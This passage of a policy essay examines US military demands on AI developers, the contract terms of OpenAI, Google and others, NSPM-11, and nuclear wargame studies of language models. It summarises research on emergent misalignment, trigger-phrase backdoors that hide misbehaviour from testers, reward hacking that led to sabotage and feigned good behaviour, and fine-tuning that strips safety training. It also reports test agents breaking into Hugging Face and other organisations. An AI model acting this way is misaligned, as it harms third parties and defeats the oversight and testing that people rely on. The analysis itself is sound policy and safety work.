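The dispute also hurt the administration politically. At the main stage of the D.C. Circuit case, the court's docket lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the Pentagon. The fifteen came from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, and the Industry Trade Associations (2026), among others. The briefs did not win the case for Anthropic, but an administration that wants the technology industry's help has reason to care about this opposition.

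Negotiation, the mildest form of pressure, got the government the most of what it asked for. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions during talks over a new contract, before Hegseth made any recorded threat. It kept those two despite the threats and penalties that followed, and the Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth had praised.

Other developers could not count on holding out as Anthropic did. Anthropic had a fast-growing business outside government, enough money for two lawsuits at once and a model that agencies still wanted after the ban. A smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors might have run out of customers before a judge heard its case. Unless the full D.C. Circuit overturns the September ruling, an official who wants a clause changed can now also privately remind such a company that a federal appeals court has upheld the exclusion of a supplier for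 refusing such a change.

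## Whether concessions to the state weaken safety elsewhere

The fifth premise of the state demand argument is that lifting limits for the state makes AI less safe for everyone else. This could happen if developers undercut each other's limits to win contracts, if one of them loosened its company-wide safety policy, if training a model to refuse less changed its behaviour in other ways, or if secrecy hid the damage. Such undercutting is the best documented of these, though so far only within government contracts. No public evidence connects the best-known change to such a policy with the Pentagon. The effect of training is well established in the laboratory, but nobody has demonstrated it in a government version of a model. The secrecy is real, but claims about what it hides are conjecture.

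### What other developers accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Little else is public about most of the agreements. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that Congress had received no details beyond that phrase.

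OpenAI has published the most about its agreement with the Pentagon. It signed the deal on 27 February, hours after Trump banned Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company accepts use "for all lawful purposes" but lists several limits it kept. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI operates the safeguards, including classifiers it can update, and its security-cleared staff are involved. OpenAI also names three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

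If this works as described, OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon attacked Anthropic for wanting a say in operations, yet it let OpenAI run and update the safeguards on a live system. A developer can evidently sign an "any lawful use" clause and still keep technical limits.

OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than the company's list of forbidden uses. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI replies that the contract fixes today's laws and policies in place, so a later change would not loosen the limit. But the published text gives a date for only one policy, the directive, and that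 date appears in a sentence about testing. The cloud-only rule is probably the stronger protection, since a weapon that must work without a connection can't rely on a distant data centre.

OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days. Language it published on 2 March bars deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This would bar an analyst from profiling a city's residents with purchased location data, but because the ban applies to intentional surveillance, it would not clearly protect Americans whose records the analyst collected while looking for someone else. A former Pentagon official quoted by The Intercept (2026) called that qualification a "get out of jail free card".

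OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but it published no contract language for this. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Carson is not a neutral source, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

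### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also sought changes to the model itself. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document called for a version with "minimal refusal rates". The government released the document after The Intercept sued. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number as the first document.

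OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

Whichever account is right, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals as well as a looser usage policy. This is the clearest evidence so far that its demands extended to training. If OpenAI's account is right, a developer refused such a demand and still won the larger contract three weeks later.

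### Google and the rest

Google accepted broader terms in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the deal allows "all lawful use" and said it was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The details come from The Information, a technology news site. According to the agreement as quoted by 9to5Google, Google must help adjust its "safety settings and filters at the government's request", whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own.

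Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The condition about human oversight could apply to both uses, which would make mass surveillance acceptable if it had such oversight. "Should not" is also weaker than "shall not". Google gave up any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

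The agreements compare as follows, though the Google terms come from press reports:

| Company | Permitted use | Control of the safeguards | Stated limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | OpenAI runs them in the cloud | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of weapons where human control is required |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" go without human oversight; no veto |
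| SpaceX (xAI) | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |
| Nvidia, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Not public, but users can modify open models | Not public |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |

Unlike the others, Nvidia and Reflection work on open models, which customers can run and alter themselves. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that this makes Nvidia's models suitable for tailoring to defence work. A developer cannot withdraw such a model once the customer has a copy, and the customer can train away its refusals. Reflection had not released any model when it signed.

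Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's. That may be true of the basic permission, but OpenAI's published safeguards differ from Google's reported ones. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* is more careful and says the other companies "presumably" accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI.

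### Whether competition is lowering the limits

The order of events fits the theory that developers undercut each other. News outlets reported xAI's agreement to put its model on classified systems on 23 February. The next day, Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI signed four days later, and Google signed on looser terms in April. Warren also cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. If so, they were deliberately using competition to put pressure on Anthropic.

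But developers also kept or added some restrictions. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and OpenAI added surveillance limits after signing, while under heavy public criticism. OpenAI also wrote that it had delayed classified work until its safeguards were ready and had asked for the same terms to be available to every developer. Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported, and still got its classified contract.

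Two contracts are also too few to establish a trend. Google may have bargained differently, or cared less about who adjusts the filters. But a supplier that insists on contractual prohibitions now competes with eight others that have accepted the Pentagon's basic condition, which weakens its position in the next negotiation over military work. None of the known terms requires a company to loosen the model it sells to the public, and no reported change to a public model has been traced to them.

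### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened a commitment that covered its public models, and the timing looks suspicious. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

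Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first, according to thezvi's reading of the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

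Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also wrote that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. In its announcement (Anthropic, 2026), the company presents the change as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

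The shared date is weak evidence of a connection with the Pentagon. Rewriting a policy of this kind takes longer than an afternoon, so the meeting with Hegseth cannot have caused the change. Dropping the pledge to pause did not meet any of the Pentagon's demands, which were about contractual limits. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

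Talks with the Pentagon, under way since the autumn, may have influenced the decision indirectly, since a company that expects to lose government work to less cautious rivals has another reason to worry about falling behind. But no public document or testimony shows that they did. Anthropic's stated argument would still apply if the Pentagon had never bought a model, because other developers were also competing for ordinary customers.

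The episode therefore supports the race model better than it supports the state demand argument. Anthropic lowered a safety commitment because it feared that rivals would not match it. A government could reduce that fear by imposing the same rule on all developers, so the state may have contributed more to the change by failing to regulate than by its demands as a customer.

It is also hard to say how much protection the public lost, because Anthropic's old pledge was voluntary and the company could amend it whenever it chose. By 8 July its policy had already reached version 3.4.

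### What narrow training can do to a model

Even if a developer modifies only a government version of its model, that version may change in ways the developer didn't intend. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Researchers started with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, and trained it further on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples contained opinions about people, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave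 none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

The comparison models are more informative about government versions. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained a model on secure code. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it to teach a security class. The code had the same flaws as in the original examples, which suggests that the model trained on those examples had learned something like an intention to harm the user.

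Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted about 65% of the requests in a standard test, compared with about 4% for the model trained on insecure code. Yet it rarely gave hostile answers to the open-ended questions. Training can therefore make a model refuse less largely without making its answers hostile.

Later work confirmed and extended the main result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. They found it in models with as few as half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced much of the effect to internal patterns associated with a "toxic persona". They restored good behaviour by training on a few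 hundred harmless examples.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested conditions closer to how companies actually train models. Using Anthropic's own training tasks, they let a model learn to cheat on programming tests. The model then attempted sabotage and feigned good behaviour. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

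These results do not imply that every government version is dangerous. Training a model to analyse foreign malware for an authorised customer is closer to the security class example than to the hidden flaws. Training for "minimal refusal rates" would most resemble the training that produced the model that complied with harmful requests. The main risk there is that the model helps its users with things it should have declined.

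The danger would be greater if a developer trained a model on tasks in which it deceived or harmed the person it was working for, or rewarded it for breaking rules to reach a goal. Some military work involves deception, but it is normally aimed at an opponent with the user's knowledge. Nobody has published an experiment that tests whether a model still distinguishes between deceiving an opponent and deceiving its user after training on realistic military tasks. Outsiders also don't know what examples developers use to train government versions, so whether this danger applies to Claude Gov or its competitors is conjecture.

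Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, but almost only when the phrase was present. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model as safe. A developer may likewise want the government version of its model to treat national security requests differently from ordinary ones. Testing that version on ordinary prompts would then reveal little about what it does on classified work.

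### What outsiders cannot check

The May agreements cover two kinds of classified network. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 handles information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7 is for more sensitive work. Independent researchers can buy access to a public model, send it thousands of prompts and publish its failures, but they can't see the prompts or answers on these networks. They also may not know how the model used there differs from the public version.

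Outsiders mostly can't read the contracts. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle reports that the Pentagon blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet produced, may contain one.

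Other records are public in principle but hard to find. Newsletter writer Jack Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Cyber Command had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI, which only people with a government login could view. The contract was active on 2 March, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its service. The contract does not contradict the announcement, since Cyber Command is formally a military command. But one officer has long led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so readers of the announcement would have wanted to know about the contract.

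The Pentagon has disclosed little about testing. When it awarded the first contracts in 2025, its AI office did not fully answer DefenseScoop's questions about whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models. In May 2026 the Pentagon cited the 1.3 million people who had used GenAI.mil as proof of success, but that figure shows demand, not accuracy. Two months after the announcement, Warren, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees the armed forces, was still asking by letter how the department checks targeting information produced by AI and how it compares different companies' models.

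Developers may not know how governments use their models either. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. A company in that position cannot learn from its model's mistakes unless the customer reports them.

Secrecy about faults in a government model could affect people outside government, because the government and public versions usually share most of their training, and a fault in one may exist in the other. If an analyst finds that a model invents sources under certain conditions and the report stays classified, hospitals and banks may keep using a model with the same fault. There is no public example of this, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because secrecy would also hide any cases.

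Some secrecy is unavoidable because an enemy could exploit a detailed list of a military model's failures. People with clearances, such as inspectors general and congressional committees, can examine material withheld from the public. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, criticises the present arrangements for "minimal transparency" but does not argue that every record should be open. The Pentagon could publish its testing methods, the general terms of its contracts and a count of serious incidents while keeping targets and prompts secret. It could also give developers descriptions of faults with the classified details removed.

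### The reply that separate versions are enough

Those who see little danger to the public argue that a government version is a separate copy of the model, so training it does not change the public model's weights. No published evidence shows that Claude Gov made Anthropic's commercial models more permissive. A separate version may even protect the public models, because a developer that can satisfy the Pentagon with it has less reason to loosen restrictions on the public ones.

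This answers most of the concern about training, but traits can pass between models that never share edited weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model trained on another model's output, such as lists of numbers, acquired some of that model's preferences even though the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base. A developer that trained its next public model on a government version's output could therefore pass on unwanted behaviour. Classified output should not leave its network, so this risk applies mainly to material the developer generates itself, and there is no sign that any developer has trained a public model this way.

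A stolen public model would be almost as useful to a thief as a stolen government version, which weakens the more familiar objection about theft. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of an earlier OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone able to steal a frontier model's weights could do something similar. The government version adds danger more because it is another copy to guard than because it lacks refusals, and a classified network is probably one of the safer places to keep it.

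Separation also costs money. OpenAI and Google can afford to train, test and maintain several versions, while a small supplier may prefer to make one model that suits its largest customer. With an open model, everyone can download the same weights, so if Reflection trained its first model to refuse few requests to please the Pentagon, the public would get that model too. But the Pentagon has less reason to ask for this than it would with a closed model, because it can remove the refusals from its own copy.

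## Reliability and control as government aims

A government loses something itself when its AI fails, so it has its own reasons to demand safer models. The fullest official statement of this interest is NSPM-11, the directive on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. In it, the White House tells the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies to make sure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines each word:

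- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

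A model that counts vehicles in satellite images is reliable if it counts correctly in the clear daylight images it was bought for, and robust if it still works when smoke covers half the road. Staff can steer it if they can make it count only armoured vehicles. They can control it if they notice a run of wrong counts and can stop the model.

Trump ordered the Pentagon, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI against national security needs by 3 October. He also told agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities and asked for a test range if Congress funds it.

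The White House also wants to prevent companies from interfering with AI systems the government uses. The memo requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of a system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. In the memo, the condition about knowledge and approval may apply only to modification, but the White House fact sheet also applies it to disabling and degrading.

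Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, had "absolutely no question" that the provisions on companies came from the Anthropic dispute. Yet Claude Gov already met this rule, because Anthropic could not access a deployed model. OpenAI's agreement fits the rule less easily, because OpenAI runs the safeguards and can update the classifiers, although the government may have approved that in advance.

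### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. Concern about unreliable AI appears throughout the older memorandum too. The risks it listed for agencies included poor performance on tasks outside a system's training, operators who do not understand the system's limits, and deliberate manipulation by foreign states (White House, 2024).

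A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), turned these worries into procedures. Before using AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, an agency had to write a risk assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators, partly to keep them from trusting it too much. If the tests did not confirm that the system would work as intended, the agency was not supposed to use it.

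The framework also listed prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties unless they had tested it rigorously and the work was overseen by trained staff. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

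NSPM-11 has no such list. It bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", censorship and ideological bias, and leaves the detailed rules to a policy due within 90 days and a classified annex.

Informed readers disagree about how much this matters. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds the June directives more careful than what Trump issued in 2025. EPIC objects that agencies no longer have a framework for protecting people's rights.

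All three can be right because they compare different things. The safeguards that help a commander, such as testing and monitoring, remained after the change of president. The specific bans that protected other people were replaced by a general duty to obey the law. Even with those bans in place, the word "solely" let an agency track protesters if it could name one further reason, and agencies could waive the required precautions for high-impact uses. Neither the framework nor NSPM-11 gives anyone a right to sue.

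The change from Biden to Trump in who tests AI is smaller than it can seem, because Biden's NSM-25 expressly left the evaluation of AI for the government's own security work to the agencies that would use it. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), NSM-25 limits the civilian standards body to voluntary tests for public dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes a larger change, writing that Biden sent the testing of frontier models to the civilian body and that Trump brings it in-house. Trump's NSPM-11 adds a common method for the agencies' evaluations.

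### Whose control

The White House defines a system as reliable if it performs "as required" and steerable if it pursues "a given set of objectives", but does not specify who sets the requirements or objectives. "Control" can mean an operator's power over the system, the state's power over its supplier, or the public's power over the state.

The White House uses "controllability" to mean that an operator can control a machine through records of what it does, staff who can interpret them and a working switch. Nearly everyone in the debate wants this.

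The government controls its suppliers through the rule against outside interference and the threat to end contracts. As far as the law allows, agencies must drop companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memo, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to Breaking Defense, these exceptions allow for the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, told the outlet that the policy will be effective only if officials write it into individual contracts.

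Tighter government control over a developer can make faults in a deployed model harder to fix. Suppose a developer discovers that a model sometimes deletes records to hide failed tasks. If the developer has access to the model, it can fix the fault for every customer within hours. Under NSPM-11, it would have to tell the government and wait. Waiting may be the better choice during an operation, when a hurried fix could do more damage than the fault. But the government then needs its own staff available at any hour to judge the fix, and it needs to notice the deleted records itself if the developer doesn't.

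The public's control is the least developed of the three. The White House describes a chain of command in which soldiers answer to their commanders, commanders to the President and the President to the voters. Everyone in that chain except the voters belongs to the executive branch. Small Wars Journal (2026), an online military journal, says this arrangement makes commanders "personally accountable". However, the memo prescribes no penalty for a commander who breaks the policy, while a supplier who does so can lose its contract. EPIC adds that the memo refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional rights also protect non-citizens in the United States.

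Nguyen thinks the dispute with Anthropic left open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to write the surveillance ban and the testing requirements into law. Horowitz approves of holding commanders accountable but warns that this works only if those enforcing the rules respect institutional checks. He questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Elections also give voters little control over surveillance programmes they have never heard of.

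### Models as leaders and advisers in a crisis

Wargame experiments show why an armed force should care about reliability in the operator's sense. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play out conflicts among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) later summarized the escalations in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* as sudden and following no reliable pattern. The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old.

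In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. Each side then chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the affected side knew.

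Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure may be somewhat high, because he counts any game in which a model reached or passed the level of tactical use, and some of the higher options are only threats of a larger strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. No model picked one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

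GPT-5.2's behaviour would worry a military tester most. It reached the tactical nuclear level 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. An officer who had tested it only without deadlines would have recommended it as a cautious adviser. In the White House's terms, its restraint was not robust. Payne ran only a dozen games with deadlines, however, and he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios.

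The games were also artificial. The countries were fictional, one side's leader was given a risk-tolerant personality, and the players had victory conditions to meet. Only models took part, so the games don't show whether human players with the same instructions would also have escalated. An earlier wargame about a US–China crisis provides some evidence on this point. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues found that models in that game were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

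Staff are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it lead a country. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models in this simpler role of adviser. They wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In a crisis scenario, the model had to recommend either no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

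A model gave the same answer in all five runs on 43% of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could get opposite advice about a nuclear threat, and each would see only one answer.

Some of this variation comes from the test itself, which used a setting that leaves randomness in a model's choice of words and shuffled the order of the options each time. A military system could use a less random setting and give steadier answers. But steadier answers aren't necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses.

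The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added pressure did. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and GPT's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on most of the others.

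Every model in the benchmark avoided nuclear use in at least 98% of its crisis answers, but nuclear use was routine in Payne's games. The two studies tested only some of the same models, and the models answered single questions in the benchmark but played up to 40 turns against an opponent in the games. The discrepancy is a practical problem for a defence ministry because a model that passes a questionnaire may still behave quite differently in a long crisis. Experts have not answered the benchmark's questions, so nobody knows whether human advisers would answer more consistently than the models.

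### Agents that exceed their orders

An officer can ignore a model's bad advice but may be too late to stop an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, if it acts before anyone reads its report. Klare lists evidence that models circumvented their guardrails as one reason the Trump administration changed course in June 2026. More serious cases came to light that summer.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured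 tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In another incident that year, a developer's agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Generals have strong reasons to fear AI agents that break into systems without orders. If a military agent broke into an ally's health system, the ally couldn't know that nobody had ordered it. An intrusion into a rival's network could look like the start of a war. Even a harmless intrusion would reveal the agent's methods.

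The Hugging Face attack also shows that a shutdown switch is of little use without monitoring. The agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. The White House's definition of control begins with the ability to monitor a system, so by that definition OpenAI had lost control of its agents for about a week.

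The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened in tests, some of them badly set up, so we can't tell from them how often a well-contained agent would cause a similar breach. But a military cyber unit would give its agents similar tasks, and would sometimes have to run those agents on live networks, where containment is harder.

### Which safeguards a defence ministry wants for itself

Fearing these failures does not give a ministry reason to want every safety measure. The table lists six common measures. The last column covers only the ministry's interest as a user, not what the law or its officials' consciences may require.

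| Safety measure | Whom it mainly protects | Does a defence ministry have its own reason to want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy testing | Users, and people affected by their decisions | Yes, because wrong answers waste resources and lose battles |
| Resistance to tampering | Users, and anyone an intruder could harm through the system | Yes, because enemies will try to tamper |
| Obedience to shutdown | Everyone the system could harm | Yes if the ministry holds the switch, no if the supplier does |
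| Refusal of weapons help | Potential victims of an attack | In models that others use, but rarely in its own |
| Bars on surveillance | People the state might watch | Little, apart from avoiding scandals and lawsuits |
| Developer monitoring | Other customers and the public, sometimes the user | Partly: it finds faults, but it exposes secrets and gives the company leverage |

Even a ministry that clearly wants a safeguard may want less of it than other people need. Suppose a targeting model mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle. The ministry loses a missile and some of its reputation, but the family may be killed. A ministry that counted only its own losses would stop improving the model too early. The 2024 framework addressed this by requiring rigorous testing before AI could estimate civilian casualties. A ministry can also choose to give those casualties great weight, and many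 officers would insist on it, but for moral or legal reasons rather than to limit the ministry's own losses.

Whether a government wants a model to refuse help with weapons depends on who is asking. A ministry would want a model to refuse to design a nerve agent for a terrorist, but its own chemists need answers in order to build defences. It may also want the model to refuse a supply clerk who asks the same question as the chemists. It can do this by tying permissions to each person's job, which would be more precise than training the model to refuse everyone.

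### A perfectly reliable model

A model with no technical faults would never invent a fact, could not be altered by an intruder, would do exactly what its operator asked, and would stop the moment the operator told it to. The head of an intelligence agency could still order it to identify everyone who attended a protest against the government and to follow their phones for a year, knowing that no law permits this.

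By the evening the model has a complete and accurate list of the protesters. It has done what the agency required, and the agency could have stopped it at any point. Yet in this case every improvement in accuracy makes the public less safe. A less accurate model would have missed many of the protesters and listed some strangers by mistake. Such errors would have harmed the strangers and protected the protesters poorly, but fewer protesters would have been watched.

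A defender of NSPM-11 can answer that an unlawful order violates the memo. The White House bars unlawful surveillance, requires AI to operate lawfully, and defines the chain of command as authority exercised for "a lawful objective". On that reading, a model that carries out a plainly unlawful order fails the government's standard, and agencies should buy models that refuse such orders.

That is a good answer, but it conflicts with the rule against outside interference. If a developer trained the refusal into the model, an agency could claim that the developer had kept the power to prevent the system's use. The D.C. Circuit has already treated trained refusals as a form of manipulation under a different legal text. An agency could avoid the conflict by writing the refusal into its own requirements, so that the model refuses on the government's behalf. The memo neither prohibits nor requires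 this.

If the agency's lawyers have wrongly approved the order, a model that refused it would be overruling them, and few people would want software to have that power. If the model complies, the protesters depend on a court or an inspector to correct the lawyers. An operator needs records to control the model, and an inspector could use the same records to reconstruct who asked for what. They would protect the protesters only if the inspector could obtain them and the agency could not delete them.

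### How far the counterargument holds

The counterargument's first premise, that unreliable AI harms the state that uses it, is well supported. A model that gives inconsistent assessments of the same nuclear threat is a bad adviser, and an agent that attacks the wrong network can start a crisis. The premise that governments recognise this danger also holds for the United States, where two administrations with very different views on AI regulation both acknowledged it in writing.

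Governments want the same safeguards as everyone else for keeping AI agents within their task, but not for limiting surveillance. Their need for reliable tools therefore cannot replace the limits Anthropic fought over.

A government that needs a safeguard may still be unwilling to wait for it. Testing takes time, so *k*, the cost of safety in the race model, is above zero even for measures a ministry wants, and an official with a 30-day deadline will feel the delay every month. Shanahan, who thinks NSPM-11 emphasises the right things about testing, told Breaking Defense that speed without testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

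Finally, officials have to choose the right measure when they compare models. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost all four of its games against the others. Claude won all six of its games, typically by escalating as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike. A ministry choosing an adviser by win rate would have picked Claude. It would have preferred GPT-5.2 only if it had counted nuclear escalation as a loss.

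## Whether governments act on these aims

Testing an AI system before soldiers rely on it takes staff, money and time, so a government's staffing and procedures are better evidence of how much it wants reliable AI than its directives are. In the United States this evidence is mixed. The Pentagon has left most posts in its responsible-AI office empty and halved the number of its independent weapons testers, but it has also written strict rules for software that AI helps to produce.

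### The GAO's ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). The projects included an AI agent and software that recognises targets automatically. GAO asked how far each team followed six "responsible AI" tenets, which the deputy secretary of defense had set out in a 2021 memo. Under the tenets, teams should test and monitor their systems, train users and write responsible-AI standards into each project's requirements.

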